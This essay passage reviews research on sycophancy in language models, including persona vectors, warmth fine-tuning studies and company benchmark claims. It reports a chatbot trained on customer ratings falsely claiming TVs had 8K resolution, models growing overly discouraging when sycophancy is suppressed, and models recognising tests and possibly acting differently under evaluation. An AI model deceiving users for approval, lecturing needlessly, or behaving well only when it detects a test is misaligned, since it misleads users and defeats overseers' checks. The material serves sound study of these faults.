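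The method was designed to reduce harmful replies, so its success doesn't show that an AI judge resists flattery. A principle can direct the judge to consider accuracy, and Sharma and colleagues' reward model picked less sycophantic replies when asked for truthful ones. But an AI judge is trained on human writing, and often on human preferences too, so it may have similar biases. If it favors confident replies, as Leng and colleagues found with reward models, it will do so in every comparison, whereas human raters differ from one another and their errors sometimes cancel out.

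AI judges can also reward pleasing falsehoods. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used Llama 3.1 70B to play customers who talked to a shopping chatbot and then rated it. Only the chatbot could see a table of each product's features. Training on these ratings taught a Llama 2 chatbot to claim, for example, that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted when neither did. The judge played an ordinary customer and had no principles to follow, so this result is more a warning about AI ratings in general than a test of Constitutional AI.

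### Judging after the consequences

Liang and colleagues try to address this by delaying the rating. In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, the customer rates the conversation only after deciding what to buy and seeing a model's simulation of what happens next. A customer who has found out that the television isn't 8K will rate the false claim lower.

They measured how well each purchase served the customer:

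- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $800 and $1,000, buying the dearer one scores 0.8.

When customers gave ratings immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but this score fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. Both satisfaction and the score rose when customers gave ratings after the simulated outcome. The researchers found a similar pattern with restaurant recommendations and course advice. In a study with real people, the chatbot trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome improved participants' outcomes as well as their satisfaction. It also did better on TruthfulQA, a general test of whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, although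 its training covered only shopping.

The simulated outcome will sometimes be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this does limited damage as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes. But the method needs consequences that a model can simulate well. A model can check whether a television is 8K against a table of features. It has no such reference for how a quarrel between friends would turn out, and a model that had learned the Great Wall myth might simulate an audience that applauds the line.

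### Steering the model's internal activity

*Persona vectors*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. As Lambert explains, the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. Software records the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction v, which developers can add to the activity h while the model writes:

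h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. Developers can also use the vector to monitor the model, for example to check whether fine-tuning has shifted it towards flattery.

Earlier results with a similar technique were mixed. Papadatos and Freedman report that Rimsky and colleagues reduced sycophancy in two Llama 2 chat models by subtracting such a direction, but adding it unexpectedly reduced sycophancy too. The technique also did not generalize well to open-ended questions. One possible reason is that a single direction may capture only one kind of sycophancy, since Jain, Yost and Abdullah found that different kinds involve different internal activity.

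Lambert also describes later work that combined several vectors, including a pair for each of the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Combining vectors could help a developer who wants a chatbot to agree less but stay just as warm, if agreement and warmth can be separated.

### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked the models factual and medical questions with known answers.

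The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is well above the average, so it must describe particular models or conditions. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and school maths hardly fell, except in the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

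Any fine-tuning might do some damage, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had a less cautious title and included this control for only two models.

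Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that separating the effect of warmth from that of the training data requires a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a version that kept the original replies. These are the percentages of correct answers on three tests that both groups used:

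| Test and model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen3 8B | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| TruthfulQA: DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| TriviaQA: Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| TriviaQA: Qwen3 8B | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| TriviaQA: DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| MedQA: Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| MedQA: Qwen3 8B | 66 | 63 | 62 |
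| MedQA: DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Training on the original replies lowered every score. Training on the warm replies did worse than training on the originals in four comparisons, better in four and equally well in one. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the single questions in the tests.

This weakens the claim that warmth caused the errors, but it doesn't explain why cold training on similar data did no harm. Short, direct replies may suit factual tests, which would make the cold models look better than neutral ones. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which could have changed the models more. Training the same models on original, cold and warm versions of the same conversations would help settle the question.

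Some of Shi and colleagues' own results still count against warmth. In a second experiment, they used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version had warm replies throughout, and the other matched the tone to the task: direct for maths, professional for medicine, firm when a user pressed an opinion and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage to maths and factual recall disappeared with both versions. But on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, Llama's honesty score fell from 50% to 27% with warm replies and to 42% with matched tones. The other two models also did worse with warm replies than with matched tones. The matched version's firm replies to pushy users may explain part of that difference.

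None of this training did much to reduce agreement with users' opinions. Llama avoided siding with the user on 3.7% of questions before training and 9.6% after training with matched tones. The best system prompt Shi and colleagues tried raised the figure to about 23%, so prompting worked better than fine-tuning here, though neither worked well.

Training for warmth may also make models easier to trick into harmful replies. Cheung and Yang (2026) report this effect in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found little change in how often their models refused harmful requests. Cheung and Yang suspect that the training data may be responsible. A model trained only on pleasant exchanges has few examples of staying friendly while refusing to give way. They propose adding examples that pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies.

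### What companies report, and what other tests find

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch. Its report on Astra describes alignment tests that a model must pass before the company uses it widely internally. Behavioural tests can therefore now delay a model, but OpenAI introduced these because of Astra's hacking ability and autonomy, so they aren't evidence that a sycophancy score has ever delayed one.

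The published figures on sycophancy mostly concern slightly older models. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons at length. A companion page, Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, reports that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in preliminary tests. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment of companies' statements. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 says that sycophancy is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

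Another test ranks OpenAI's models in the opposite order. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists a sycophancy rate of 34% for GPT-4o and 53% for the newer GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 53%, and Gemini 3 Flash 68%. With 100 test items, each figure could easily be off by 10 points, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the 19-point gap between the OpenAI models.

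The results don't directly contradict each other, because the tests measure different things and GPT-5.2 isn't the GPT-5 that OpenAI first tested. GPT-4o's 14.5 and 34 aren't on the same scale either. A percentage fall is hard to interpret without the starting level, because an 80% reduction could take a model from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. The companies may also test a model outside its app, where Klem and Peters usually found less sycophancy. The claims are good evidence that a company's model improved on the company's own test, but not that one company's chatbot flatters less than another's.

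### Over-correction and evasion

A developer can reduce agreement by making a model disagree with everybody. If a user correctly says that the Great Wall can't be seen from the Moon, a model with this fault might look for an exception. Tests need to include users who are right, as Fein and colleagues' tests did. Otherwise, this fault will look like progress.

Anthropic also measures a related fault, "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It reports that these increased slightly in Sonnet 5 while sycophancy fell. The increase may be a small drawback, but it suggests that reducing one fault can worsen the other. OpenAI faced a commercial version of this problem when users complained that GPT-5 was cold and managers worried that those users would leave.

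Matching the tone to the request seems better than using one level of warmth for everything. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in all its replies, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional matters avoided the loss. But the same instruction to be warm in all replies raised Llama's score on school maths from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt also led it to work through the problem.

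Evasion is harder to measure. Training can favour whatever a penalty misses, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If a probe detects open praise, training may leave subtler agreement untouched. Sun and Wang's experiment suggests that people trust agreement more when it comes without compliments, so a penalty that removed only the obvious flattery could make the remaining agreement more persuasive.

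Recent models also sometimes recognise tests. OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo 54,218 internal coding tasks. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's written reasoning on 9.6% of them, and in Sol's on 2.8%. OpenAI also found that reasoning about how a reply will be graded increased slightly during training. These were mostly tests of coding and security, so they are only indirect evidence about flattery. But a model that was blunt when it recognised a sycophancy test and agreeable otherwise would pass a release check, and the company would have to look for the problem in ordinary conversations after launch.
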